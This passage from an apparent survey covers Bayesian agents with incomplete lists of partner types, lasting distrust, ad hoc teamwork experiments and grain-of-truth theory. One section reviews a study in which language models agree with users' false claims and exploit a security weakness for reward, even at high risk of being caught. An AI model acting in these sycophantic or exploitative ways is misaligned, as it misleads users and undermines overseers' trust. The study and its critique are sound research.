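Lasting distrust of the conditional newcomer depends on several conditions, and removing each one has a different effect.

The first is that the incumbent's list contains no conditional type. The method allows one, since a type can respond to the entire history. If the list included the newcomer's true pattern of 85% and 30%, that type would gain 0.028 a round on "adversary" even while the incumbent guarded. The incumbent would eventually find it, but the evidence would take about 160 guarded rounds to favour it by 100 to 1.

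Whether distrust becomes permanent also depends on how strongly the newcomer retaliates. If the newcomer helped 85% of the time whatever the incumbent did, the log odds of "ally" would rise by 0.91 in guarded rounds too, and an incumbent that was 99% sure of "adversary" would typically engage again after about five rounds. Mild retaliation would only delay this. If the newcomer's helping rate fell only to 70% when the incumbent was guarded, the log odds would still rise by about 0.26 a round, and the same incumbent would engage again after about 16 rounds.

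Occasional exploration does little to correct the false belief that a newcomer is an adversary. Suppose an incumbent is convinced of this but still engages in one round out of ten as a test. The newcomer helps in 85% of the tests, but the incumbent pools them with the guarded rounds, so its log odds of "ally" still fall by an average of 1.24 a round. They would rise only if it engaged in more than 62% of rounds, while believing each engagement to be a mistake. More generally, Esponda and Pouzo point out that agents with misspecified models can hold false beliefs that depend on their own actions even if they never stop experimenting.

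An incumbent that explores only when it expects to learn something useful would not run these tests, because neither of the types it considers reciprocates. Albrecht and colleagues mention earlier work by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, who based exploration with types on the value of information.

Tests would be much more effective if the incumbent treated engaged rounds as evidence only about how the newcomer behaves when engaged. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack call a problem in which an agent treats its actions as separate in this way a subjective bandit problem, after slot machines with unrelated payouts. If the incumbent started with a 3.4% belief that the newcomer is an ally in engaged rounds, three or four tests would typically raise that belief above 40%. This change in effect adds conditional types, since the incumbent now allows that the newcomer could be an ally when engaged and an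 adversary when guarded against.

Exploration also works much better early on, before the guarded rounds have accumulated. If the incumbent starts 90% sure of "ally" and engages in the first ten rounds whatever happens, its chance of ending up guarding forever falls from about 14% to under 3%. Against a true adversary, it would lose 6 on average over those ten rounds, whereas an incumbent following its beliefs would usually have stopped engaging after one or two. An incumbent that started from even odds and has guarded for 40 typical rounds would need to engage for about 64 rounds before its belief recovered. In nearly all of those rounds it would expect to lose about 0.60, though it would actually gain 0.70 on average.

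The last condition is an ally type that allows for little error. If the designer defines an ally as helping in 80% of rounds instead of 95%, each harm divides the odds by 4 instead of 16. The incumbent then needs a belief above 50% to engage, but a first-round harm only lowers its belief from 90% to 69%, so it keeps engaging. The chance of permanent distrust falls from about 14% to 2%. Some risk remains because the newcomer helps 30% of the time when guarded against, which is still closer to an adversary's 20% than to an ally's 80%. The steady newcomer's problem does disappear, because the two types now fit equally well at a 50% rate of helping, which is also the rate above which engaging is worthwhile.

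### Why mistaken trust is easier to correct

An incumbent that wrongly trusts a newcomer sees the behaviour that is hurting it. With this list, it can keep engaging forever only if the newcomer helps in more than 64% of engaged rounds, and such a newcomer is worth engaging. Mistaken distrust can persist because an incumbent that guards sees only how the newcomer treats a guarded partner, while the value of engaging depends on how the newcomer treats an engaged one.

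The unequal weights of help and harm add to the difference. Suppose an incumbent starts from even odds and meets the conditional newcomer for 40 typical rounds. If it engaged throughout, it would then take 14 harms in a row to make it guard, whereas an incumbent that guarded throughout would need 38 acts of help in a row before it engaged.

The difference becomes extreme if guarding hides the newcomer's response, because the incumbent's belief then stays where it was when it began to guard. The incumbent always sees the response in the running example, but someone who avoids a stranger usually learns nothing more about him. If guarding hid the response, the incumbent could guard forever even against a true ally, which is on its list of possible types. An ally has a 5% chance of harming the incumbent in the first round. If that happened, a myopic incumbent that started out 90% confident that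 the newcomer was an ally would become only 36% confident and guard forever. In the model of Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, an agent always has a positive chance of settling permanently on an uninformative action if that action is optimal at some belief.

Patience helps in this situation, except when guarding and engaging reveal the same amount. At a belief of 36%, an incumbent that plans two rounds ahead expects to lose 0.06 by engaging now, but has a 47% chance of receiving help, which would make the next engagement worth 0.49. The whole plan is worth 0.17, so the incumbent engages. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack show that for any given uncertain belief, a sufficiently patient agent will avoid uninformative actions. But if guarding is both uninformative and the best response to an adversary, no fixed degree of patience is enough for every belief, because an incumbent close enough to certain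 that the newcomer is an adversary will still guard.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack give the example of a central bank choosing whether to float its currency or peg it to the dollar. Pegging is the better policy, and the true risk of a speculative attack on the peg is 10%, but the bank thinks the risk might be 90%. If it gives enough weight to the higher figure, it lets the currency float and never sees what would have happened under a peg. It then keeps floating forever, however much it cares about the future.

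Mistaken trust can still last a long time, or even permanently, under other conditions, such as too lenient a definition of an ally. If the designer defines an ally as helping in only 70% of rounds, the ally and adversary types fit equally well when a newcomer helps in 44% of rounds. The incumbent will then permanently trust a steady newcomer that helps in 47% of rounds, and lose 0.06 a round by doing so.

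Another case is a newcomer that changes its behaviour after building a good reputation. If it helps like a true ally for 50 rounds and then harms every time, an incumbent that started from even odds will typically keep engaging through about 25 harms before it guards. The incumbent has learned that the newcomer is an ally, and its list contains no ally that later turns hostile.

A third possibility is an opportunist that behaves well when guarded against and badly when trusted. If it helps in 80% of guarded rounds and 40% of engaged ones, acting on either belief produces evidence against that belief, so the incumbent repeatedly corrects its mistaken trust but always returns to it. In the long run, the incumbent engages in about 40% of rounds and loses an average of 0.20 in each of those.

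Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack analyse a similar cycle. A seller considers only two possible demand curves and can set one of three prices. The best price under each curve produces evidence for the other curve, while the middle price provides no evidence either way. An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price, but a patient one keeps finding it worthwhile to learn and switches between the outer prices forever. An incumbent that could avoid the opportunist altogether might similarly end its cycle by doing so.

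### When both sides have incomplete lists

The conditional newcomer reacts immediately to what the incumbent does. Suppose instead that the newcomer also forms beliefs, and thinks the incumbent is either an ally that engages in 95% of rounds or an adversary that engages in 20%. It helps in 85% of rounds when it thinks the incumbent is at least 40% likely to be an ally, and in 30% otherwise.

The incumbent and the newcomer can settle into mutual trust or mutual distrust. In mutual distrust, the incumbent never engages and the newcomer rarely helps, so each concludes that the other is an adversary, although each would cooperate with a partner it trusted. The general definition of Berk-Nash equilibrium covers such cases but leaves out attempts to influence how others will act later, so neither considers that its own caution contributes to the other's.

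Mutual distrust is harder to escape than one-sided distrust because the newcomer now remembers the incumbent's past actions. Suppose both begin from even odds and the incumbent guards for ten rounds. If it then switches to engaging, it must engage for 18 rounds in a row before the newcomer trusts it. Until then the newcomer helps only 30% of the time, so the incumbent loses about 7 in total, and its log odds of "ally" fall by about another 27. Engaging with the original conditional newcomer would have earned 0.70 a round from the start.

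The newcomer's memory can also keep cooperation from breaking down. If the newcomer starts 90% sure that the incumbent is an ally, and the incumbent engages once and then guards once, the newcomer is still 73% sure and keeps helping at the higher rate. An incumbent that guarded because of one early harm then has an 85% chance of receiving help, instead of 30%, and one act of help is enough to make it engage again. Two partners with such memories are therefore less likely to stop cooperating over a single accident, but find it harder to resume once both have collected evidence against each other.

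Published models of two-sided learning also contain this kind of feedback. Ba and Gindin (2023), whose work Esponda and Pouzo review, study two overconfident players who each learn about the return to effort. If one player's effort benefits the other, learning is mutually reinforcing, because greater effort by one leads to greater effort by the other. A small degree of overconfidence can then leave both better off. However, these players, like those of Murooka and Yamamoto, are learning about a shared environment rather than each other's character, so the results do not apply directly to the incumbent and the newcomer.

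### Is guarding reasonable given the evidence?

One could argue that the incumbent does nothing wrong by guarding. It has updated its beliefs correctly, the newcomer has harmed it in most rounds, and guarding protects it from a partner that looks dangerous. On this view, nobody should have to keep engaging with an apparent adversary just because it might be cooperative.

This defence fails for the steady newcomer because the evidence contradicts the incumbent's conclusion. The newcomer helps three times as often as the adversary type would, and anyone who counted the helps and harms would engage with it.

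The defence is stronger for the conditional newcomer, since it harms the incumbent in 70% of guarded rounds. But a newcomer that helps 30% of the time however it is treated would produce the same record. The incumbent would lose 0.40 a round by engaging with that newcomer, but gain 0.70 by engaging with the conditional one. It cannot tell the two apart from guarded rounds alone, so the case for guarding rests on the assumption that newcomers don't react to how the incumbent treats them. The incumbent made this assumption, without testing it, when it left conditional types off the list.

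If the incumbent assigned even a small probability to reciprocity, a test could be worthwhile. Suppose 100 rounds remain after a trial of five engaged rounds, and assume the trial reveals whether the newcomer reciprocates. If the newcomer helps 30% of the time regardless, the incumbent loses about 2 by running the trial. If the newcomer reciprocates, the incumbent gains about 70 over the remaining rounds. The trial is therefore worth running if the probability of reciprocity is above roughly 3%. An incumbent that assigns reciprocity zero probability will refuse the trial however many rounds remain.

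The best argument for guarding is that some harms are much worse than an act of help is good, while the running example weights the two equally. The conditional newcomer harms an engaged incumbent in 15% of rounds and helps it in 85%. If one harm were more than about 5.7 times as bad as one act of help is good, guarding would be the right choice even for an incumbent that knew exactly how the newcomer behaved.

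## What do experiments show?

A direct test of lasting misclassification would pair an agent with a cooperative partner that fits none of the partner types the agent considers, at least one of which is hostile. The test would record the agent's beliefs and run long enough for them to settle. Most experiments with unfamiliar teammates measure only team performance, and few include a hostile type among those the agent considers. Experiments with people and with language models have tested other parts of the theory separately.

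### Teammates written by strangers

In *Making Friends on the Fly* (2017), Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested an agent called PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated soccer. Different developers had written the teams independently. In the pursuit game, four predators try to catch a prey on a grid, and PLASTIC controls one of them. It first observed each of its past teams for 50,000 steps and built a model to predict that team's moves. When it joined a new team, it used the team's behaviour to determine which old model fitted best.

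Barrett and his colleagues first gave the agent a correct model of its teammates. On a 20-by-20 grid with one kind of teammate, the team caught the prey an average of 15.07 times in 500 steps, compared with 6.12 times when the agent copied its teammates. With unfamiliar teams, the agent had to rely on its old models, but it adapted quickly even when the teams came from a substantially different set. It did better when it could also watch the new team briefly and model it, so the old models must have left room for improvement. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) added a similar step to a version of PLASTIC that chooses among ready-made policies, and the new agent performed better than the original or about as well.

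An incomplete list can therefore be good enough for teamwork. But the agent could not have mistaken a teammate for an enemy in these tests, because it assumed that all its teammates shared its goals.

PLASTIC also avoids Bayes' rule, which can eliminate a good model after a single wrong prediction. If a model gave probability p to the action that the teammate took, PLASTIC multiplies the model's probability by

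1 − η(1 − p),

where η is at most 0.5, and then rescales the results to add up to one. An incumbent in the running example that used this rule with η = 0.5 would multiply the odds of "ally" by 0.975/0.60, or 1.63, after each act of help. It would divide them by 0.90/0.525, or 1.71, after each act of harm. Help and harm would then count almost equally, and the two types would tie at a helping rate of about 53% instead of 64%. The incumbent would correctly engage with the steady newcomer that helps in 60% of rounds.

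The rule would also make permanent distrust of the conditional newcomer much less likely. One early harm would lower a 90% belief in "ally" only to 84%, where Bayes' rule lowers it to 36%. An incumbent starting at 90% would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of ever starting to guard. But if the incumbent started with a strong belief in "adversary", the newcomer's 30% rate of help while guarded against would still support that belief. PLASTIC's success is therefore weak evidence of how a strictly Bayesian agent would do with the same list.

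Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to score an agent's knowledge of its teammates directly. The score is 1 if the agent predicts a teammate's action probabilities exactly, 0 if its prediction is no better than treating all actions as equally likely, and negative, down to −1, if its prediction is worse than that. They expect scores to stay above zero because an agent ought to be uncertain "rather than being confident and wrong".

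An incumbent certain that the steady newcomer is an adversary would score −0.23. With the conditional newcomer, it would score 0.68 in guarded rounds and −0.23 in engaged rounds. An experimenter who scored only the rounds the incumbent actually played would conclude that it understood the conditional newcomer fairly well.

### A confident mistake that did little harm

Beliefs about partners do appear in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, where Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced HBA. They tested it in a foraging game with two other players and eight items of food on a 10-by-10 grid. Some items were too heavy for one player to lift. The other players either followed one of four fixed rules, with a limited range of sight, or learned from the actions they had observed. HBA's list of possible types contained only the four rules with unlimited sight,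 so it never included another player's true type. Each of the other players also had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it changed type at random every 10 to 30 steps.

Over 1,000 games, HBA's team collected all the food about 83% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for three learning algorithms that did not use types. HBA also earned more than twice as much per time step as those algorithms, and more than three times as much with its best updating method.

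Six people who played the same 1,000 games collected all the food every time. The best of them earned more per step than a version of HBA that always knew the other players' true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's much greater ability to plan, so HBA's wrong types do not explain the whole gap between it and the human players.

When another player was a learner, HBA often gave a high probability to the false hypothesis that the player was following a rule such as "go to the nearest food". This hypothesis still predicted the learners' behaviour well, because they had come to behave much like these rules. They also did not coordinate effectively with anyone. Adding a method that could learn a player's behaviour from scratch did not significantly improve HBA's results.

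This shows that an agent can hold a confident false belief about a partner without losing much by it. None of the four rules described a hostile partner, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent falsely believes its partner is hostile.

HBA's best updating method would also make lasting distrust hard to sustain. It used a sum posterior that ignored everything more than about ten steps old. Suppose an incumbent in the running example started from even odds and weighted its last ten rounds equally. It would engage if the newcomer had helped in at least four of them. The conditional newcomer does so in about 35% of ten-round stretches, even while the incumbent guards, so the incumbent would soon try engaging again. The newcomer would then usually help.

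### Twenty rounds against the public

At a science exhibition in London in 2012, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA against 427 visitors aged 9 to 72. Of these, 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against an algorithm that learned how often people responded to its moves in particular ways. The order was random, and the visitors did not know which opponent was which.

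HBA's list for this game contained five types. One always cooperated, one copied its opponent's last move, and one defected if its opponent had defected in either of the last two rounds. The other two, called "optimistic" and "pessimistic", also reacted to their opponent's moves. No type defected regardless of what HBA did, so HBA, unlike the incumbent in the running example, always had some reason to expect that cooperating might change a hostile player's behaviour.

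HBA and the learning algorithm earned similar average payoffs. In more than 28% of HBA's games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened in the learning algorithm's games. HBA's games therefore had a significantly higher combined payoff, and the visitors received most of the difference.

According to HBA's posteriors, the average visitor used 4.45 types over the 20 rounds and kept each one for about five rounds. These figures may partly reflect HBA's short memory. In this experiment it gave weight only to the last six rounds, so the type it rated most probable could change quickly even if the visitor's strategy did not. A visitor who followed one strategy missing from the list might also have appeared to switch repeatedly, much as the observer of the fair coin keeps switching between two wrong hypotheses. The researchers had no independent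 record of how the visitors made their choices.

The other 241 visitors played rock-paper-scissors. HBA won 53.71% of the time, compared with 43.98% for another learning algorithm. The researchers attribute the difference to HBA noticing changes of strategy faster. This supports using a short list of simple types in a short game, but 20 rounds with a six-round memory cannot show whether a false belief would last.

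### Newer tests with unseen partners

There is no single estimate of how much worse agents perform with partners unlike those they trained with. *JaxAHT* attributes this to the lack of standard test teammates. Researchers design their own teammates and do little to check how diverse those teammates are, so results from different papers are not comparable. The JaxAHT library provides a shared set of test teammates for three common games, some hand-written, some trained and some derived from records of human play.

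Recent studies separate training partners from test partners more strictly. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for robots that assist people, includes a test in which the robot trains with five simulated partners and then works with 625 others. For training, the designers chose the five partners that cared most about speed, so that many of the test partners would have different preferences. They measured how well the robot satisfied its partners' preferences. The robot learned its policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which produces no explicit list of partner types to inspect.

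*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) tests robots that work with unfamiliar teammates to chase moving targets. A different algorithm trained each teammate, and teammates could join or leave during a chase. The researchers also changed the number and position of obstacles, and scored the robots by how often and how quickly they caught their targets. A high score would show that a robot can cope with several kinds of novelty at once, but a low score could have many causes.

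*PACT* builds teams in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar partners and changes only the pool from which the partners come. Any drop in performance should then result from the change of partners.

Even then, the agent may not have misjudged its partner. According to a 2025 analysis cited in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, standard tests can fail to distinguish poor coordination from the effects of unfamiliar situations. For example, a forward who plays very wide may draw the midfielder into parts of the field where she has never practised. She might understand exactly what he is doing and still play badly. To tell these problems apart, an experimenter would need to ask her what she expected him to do.

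Rahman and colleagues compared what several methods represented internally when agents could see only part of their surroundings. Methods based on many simulated guesses were best at representing whether there were teammates out of sight. They did not earn higher rewards, because they represented the rest of the situation and the teammates' actions poorly. Methods based on autoencoders earned more and performed better with teammates not encountered in training. An agent can therefore earn more than another while representing some facts about its team less accurately.

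People's beliefs about an artificial teammate are easier to record because an experimenter can ask about them. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which presents TALENTS, participants used seven-point scales to rate how trustworthy, predictable and committed to the task their teammate was. These ratings measure what a person thinks of the agent, not whether the agent has misjudged the person.

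### What people learn about strangers

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether people stay too distrustful because they learn whether others are trustworthy mainly by trusting them. They showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Participants underestimated how many of the strangers would honour their trust, even when they were paid for accurate estimates. Some participants then learned how every stranger had behaved, some learned only about those they had trusted, and some received no feedback. The first group became less cynical than the other two.

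A hypothetical example shows why partial feedback might have little effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 strangers would return the money, and a participant trusts the 50 who look most honest. If looks don't predict honesty, 40 of the 50 return it. She can conclude that she is good at spotting honest people and go on believing that most of the others are dishonest. Feedback on everyone would show her that 40 of the other 50 would have returned the money too.

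This is good evidence for a mechanism like the one in which an incumbent's guarding hides the newcomer's response. The missing evidence is enough to explain the error, even if the participants' hypotheses included the truth. The experiment also measured judgements of many strangers rather than a developing belief about one partner, and the strangers, who appeared on video, could not respond to being distrusted.

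Other experiments have found that errors can last even with plenty of feedback. In *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel asked participants how likely a project was to succeed after it tested positive. Only 15% of projects succeeded, and the test was right 80% of the time. Out of 100 projects, an average of 12 successes and 17 failures would test positive, so a project that tested positive had a 12 in 29 chance of success, or about 41%. Many people ignore the low base rate and answer close to 80%.

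Participants saw the outcomes of 200 rounds, but many of those who had been told the 15% and 80% figures kept giving poor answers. Participants who had not been told the figures eventually did better, because they had to learn from the outcomes. The researchers conclude that a wrong mental model can make people confident in their first answer, so they pay less attention to feedback.

Berk's theorem explains false beliefs differently. A Bayesian incumbent uses every observation and still reaches a false conclusion because the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers, whereas these participants seem to have neglected much of the evidence. Closer attention might correct their mistake but not the incumbent's. The participants were also learning about a fixed process, not a partner whose behaviour depended on theirs.

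### Language models with hypotheses about their partners

Language models let agents express hypotheses about a partner in ordinary sentences. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind. Its language model proposes descriptions of another player's strategy and uses them to predict that player's next moves. The agent favours descriptions that predict well and has the model revise or replace those that don't. In a range of competitive and cooperative games, it did better than other language-model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

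Such an agent could propose hypotheses that its designer never listed, such as that a newcomer helps only when the incumbent engages. But if the agent has been guarding for a long time, "this player usually harms me" would predict the newcomer's next move about as well as the true description. An agent that scores hypotheses by how well they predict would then have little reason to look for a better one. A test of this would have to record the agent's hypotheses as well as its final score, over many rounds with a partner that reacted to its distrust.

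The language models in *The Collaboration Gap* can exchange messages, so an incumbent may be able to learn about a newcomer from what it says as well as what it does. The benchmark measures how well the models collaborate, so they could fail because they communicated poorly, even if each had correct beliefs about its partner.

### Berk-Nash theory and six language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied Berk-Nash rationalizability to language models. This procedure narrows down what an agent with a wrong model might do in the long run. They studied sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (confidently making things up) and strategic deception, rather than beliefs about a partner. They tested six models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano.

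In the first experiment, a user makes a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model either agrees or corrects the user. It then receives a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers varied the chance of approval for each answer over a 10-by-10 grid and ran every combination ten times. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt showed the model the results of the previous ten. The researchers measured the model's behaviour in the last ten rounds of each run. They also consider the results relevant to hallucination and simple forms of deception, because their theory describes these in the same way.

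The theory predicts four patterns:

| | Correcting usually approved | Correcting usually not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing usually approved | Model may settle on either answer | Model agrees |
| Agreeing usually not approved | Model corrects | Model keeps switching |

A model would produce this table if it falsely believed that the chances of approval for agreeing with users and for correcting them add up to 100%. If users approve 70% of the time when it agrees, this belief implies that they would approve only 30% of the time when it corrects them. The model therefore keeps agreeing, even if users would approve of corrections 90% of the time. If users approve of each answer less than half the time, whichever one the model gives makes the other look better, so it keeps switching. A similar feedback loop keeps the midfielder hanging back and the monopolist changing its price.

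The models' behaviour broadly matched the four patterns. When only correcting was usually approved, the median rate of agreement with the false claims was close to zero for every model. When both answers were usually approved, results varied widely between runs, and models often kept agreeing with the false claims. When neither was usually approved, the models switched answers most often.

The second experiment concerned deception. A model could report a security weakness for a guaranteed reward of 10, or exploit it for a reward of 100 if undetected and a loss of 100 if caught. Exploiting has a higher average reward if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The researchers varied this chance from 0 to 100% and gave the models one of three prompts. An "overconfident" prompt gave the risk as below 10%, a "pessimistic" prompt gave it as above 90%, and a "conflicted" prompt told the model to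 estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

The models exploited the weakness almost every time with the overconfident prompt, even when they were certain to be caught, and almost never with the pessimistic prompt, even when there was no risk. With the conflicted prompt, they exploited it less often as the risk increased, but many still did so above the 45% threshold.

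### Does the match show that the models learn this way?

Xu and colleagues describe these results as validation of their theory. The results do show that the theory can predict broad patterns of behaviour across several models, which is a success. But Xu and colleagues recorded only what the models did, and different kinds of learning can produce the same behaviour.

A simpler learner could produce all four patterns in the sycophancy experiment without believing that the two chances of approval add up to one. It would estimate the chance of approval for each answer separately, assume 50% for any answer it hasn't given in the last ten rounds, and give whichever answer looks better. If both answers are usually approved, it tends to stay with the one it tries first. If only one is, it finds that answer and keeps giving it. If neither is, each failure makes the other answer look better, so it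 keeps switching. Its memory is too short for a reliable comparison of the two.

An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking the model to predict the score for the answer it did not give. After agreeing in ten rounds and getting approval in nine, a model with the false belief would expect a correction to be approved about 10% of the time, while the simpler learner would expect 50%. Without such a question, the results do not show which belief, if any, led to the models' choices.

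The deception experiment has a more basic problem, because its prompts prescribe much of the behaviour it tests. The overconfident prompt includes the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that follows this instruction will ignore its failures, whether or not it learns as the theory assumes. The pessimistic prompt also makes safety the model's highest priority, so it changes the model's goal as well as its beliefs. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the models learn from experience, though they may be good evidence that the models follow instructions.

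The conflicted prompt leaves more room for learning, but the theory makes a weaker prediction there. Above the 45% threshold, reporting is the only single action that can be an equilibrium, but exploiting remains rationalizable, so almost any mixture of the two fits the theory. The models' short memory could also explain why they kept exploiting. They saw only their last ten rounds, so after ten reports in a row, the prompt would contain no record of being caught, and a model might try exploiting again. Berk-Nash theory assumes that evidence accumulates over time, so these models do not closely match the agent it describes.

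Xu and colleagues justify their use of prompts by citing research that treats learning from examples in a prompt as implicit Bayesian updating. That research gives them a reason to apply the theory, but their experiments do not test whether the models update this way when choosing their own actions. The evidence would be stronger if the models output their own predictions about an unfamiliar process each round and kept a full record of past observations.

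Their mathematical model does have a direct counterpart in beliefs about a partner. A pessimistic agent that cannot imagine a risk below the threshold always takes the safe action, whatever the true risk is. Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents this way to prevent deception, and in their game a mistaken agent loses only an opportunity to exploit a weakness. But suppose that exploiting stands for engaging with a newcomer, reporting for guarding, and being caught for being harmed. An incumbent with the same restriction would guard forever against a newcomer that never harmed anyone, and with the experiment's payoffs it would give up 90 points in every round.

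## Can the set be made large enough to include every partner?

A designer who suspects that the incumbent's set of possible partners is too small can add to it. Researchers have constructed a set that includes every strategy a computer could follow, as well as agents that use the same set to reason about one another. No computer can use this set exactly, and even an incumbent that could might guard forever against a cooperative newcomer that the set includes.

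### A grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about one another's strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions of play. If the players also choose best responses, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Theorem 1 of Albrecht and colleagues adapts the result about predictions to types.

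The compatibility condition is called absolute continuity. Let P(E) be the true probability of an event E, which may concern the whole infinite course of the game, and let B(E) be the probability that a player's beliefs give it. Absolute continuity requires that

B(E) > 0 whenever P(E) > 0.

An incumbent that considers only the 95% ally and the 20% adversary violates this condition when it meets the newcomer that helps in 60% of rounds. The incumbent assigns some probability to every finite record of help and harm, but zero probability to the share of help settling at 60% in the long run, which is certain to happen.

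Grain of truth is a simpler and stricter condition. It requires a player to give the other's true strategy some probability w above zero, however small. B(E) is then at least w · P(E), so absolute continuity follows.

Players can sometimes learn to predict without meeting either condition. Suppose the incumbent considers every helping rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and its partner helps 60% of the time. The incumbent gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 60% but some probability to every range around it, so its posterior narrows towards 60%. After 30 acts of help in 50 rounds, it expects help with probability 31/52, or 59.6%.

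A broad prior doesn't always lead to correct beliefs. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that when the hypotheses have infinitely many parameters, the posterior can fail to converge on the truth even if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it.

The set is even harder to build when the partner also reasons, because the partner's strategy is then a best response to its own beliefs, and the incumbent's set must contain such best responses. Finding a large set that contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members is known as the grain of truth problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set that works in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One member never defects first. The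 best response to beliefs about these strategies is to cooperate until the other player's planned defection seems close enough and then defect first, which is also a strategy in the set. Two players with these beliefs end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

If the designer adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the set no longer contains its own best responses. A player may want to find out whether it can restore cooperation after a defection, which requires a more complicated strategy.

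### Predicting and playing well

No prediction method works against every partner. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) considers any rule that forecasts whether a partner will go left or right. The partner could go left whenever the rule gives "left" a probability of 50% or less, and right otherwise. The forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

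A player can therefore learn to predict only some strategies, and Nachbar asks whether these could include the one that a rational opponent chooses. He supposes that each player can learn to predict every strategy in some natural set, such as all those that a finite program can carry out. The set must be "neutral", which means roughly that its definition doesn't depend on payoffs and is the same for both players, and that it includes trivial variants of its members, such as one that swaps left and right. For every strategy that randomises, the set must also include a version that doesn't.

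Nachbar proves that in games where no strategy does at least as well as every other against all opposing strategies, sufficiently impatient players cannot both predict every strategy in such a set and find a best response inside it. In some games, including matching pennies, this also holds for patient players.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player uses a strategy that does not randomise. Neutrality implies that the second player's set includes a strategy that always shows the opposite face, so the first player would lose every round against it. If she could learn to predict this opponent, she would expect to lose and change her strategy. Her original strategy can therefore be a best response only if she has ruled this opponent out, which contradicts the assumption that she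 can learn to predict every strategy in the set. Randomising does not help, because a random strategy is a best response only if every strategy it mixes is also one. Adding more complicated strategies to the set does not help either, because the best responses become more complicated too.

The same problem can arise between players who want to cooperate. In another of Nachbar's examples, both players win 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they differ. Each thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses the coin. Suppose one starts with heads and the other with tails. Each then switches to match what the other has just shown, so the coins differ again. Each has now seen the other show both faces and is certain that the other is tossing the coin. Each therefore expects to break even on average with either face, and may keep showing the same one. If both do, the coins never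 match and both players lose 1 in every round.

Nachbar says his theorem shows only that such failures are possible, not that they are likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires too much, because players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Learning is therefore more promising for partners who want the same thing than for opponents trying to outguess each other.

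### When payoffs are private

Nachbar's players know each other's payoffs, but Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, consider players who do not. In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks. The second player buys the first an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, the first buys the second a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

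Suppose both care only about the current round and predict each other well. If he is sure to show tails, she predicts this and shows heads. But then he should have predicted her choice and shown heads too. No pair of definite choices is stable, so at least one of them must choose at random.

A rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to her, so her forecast of his choice would have to make them equal, given how much she likes each snack. Only finitely many histories could have occurred by any given round, so she could have reached only finitely many forecasts. If her tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts makes the options exactly equal is zero, and at least one player must therefore be predicting badly.

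Foster and Young extend this to players who plan ahead, whatever rule they use to learn from observed actions. They start with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. They then add small random amounts to the payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning the average squared error of that player's forecasts never shrinks to zero.

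Unlike an ally, these players have a reason to be unpredictable, so the theorem is a much greater obstacle to predicting adversaries than to recognising cooperative newcomers.

### A set that contains its own reasoners

An agent might also want to allow for partners that think exactly as it does. Nachbar describes a game in which two players earn 9 and 10 if they choose different actions, but 0 or 1 each if they choose the same one. Two copies of a program that never randomises will always choose the same action as each other. If the program predicted its copy's action, it would switch to the other one, but the copy would switch too, so the prediction would be wrong.

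Simulation does not solve this problem. As *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out, if program A simulates program B to decide what to do, and B simulates A, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this by giving every agent access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. An agent can ask whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must say yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

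The random answers prevent contradictions. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and this is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

To choose between two actions, an agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

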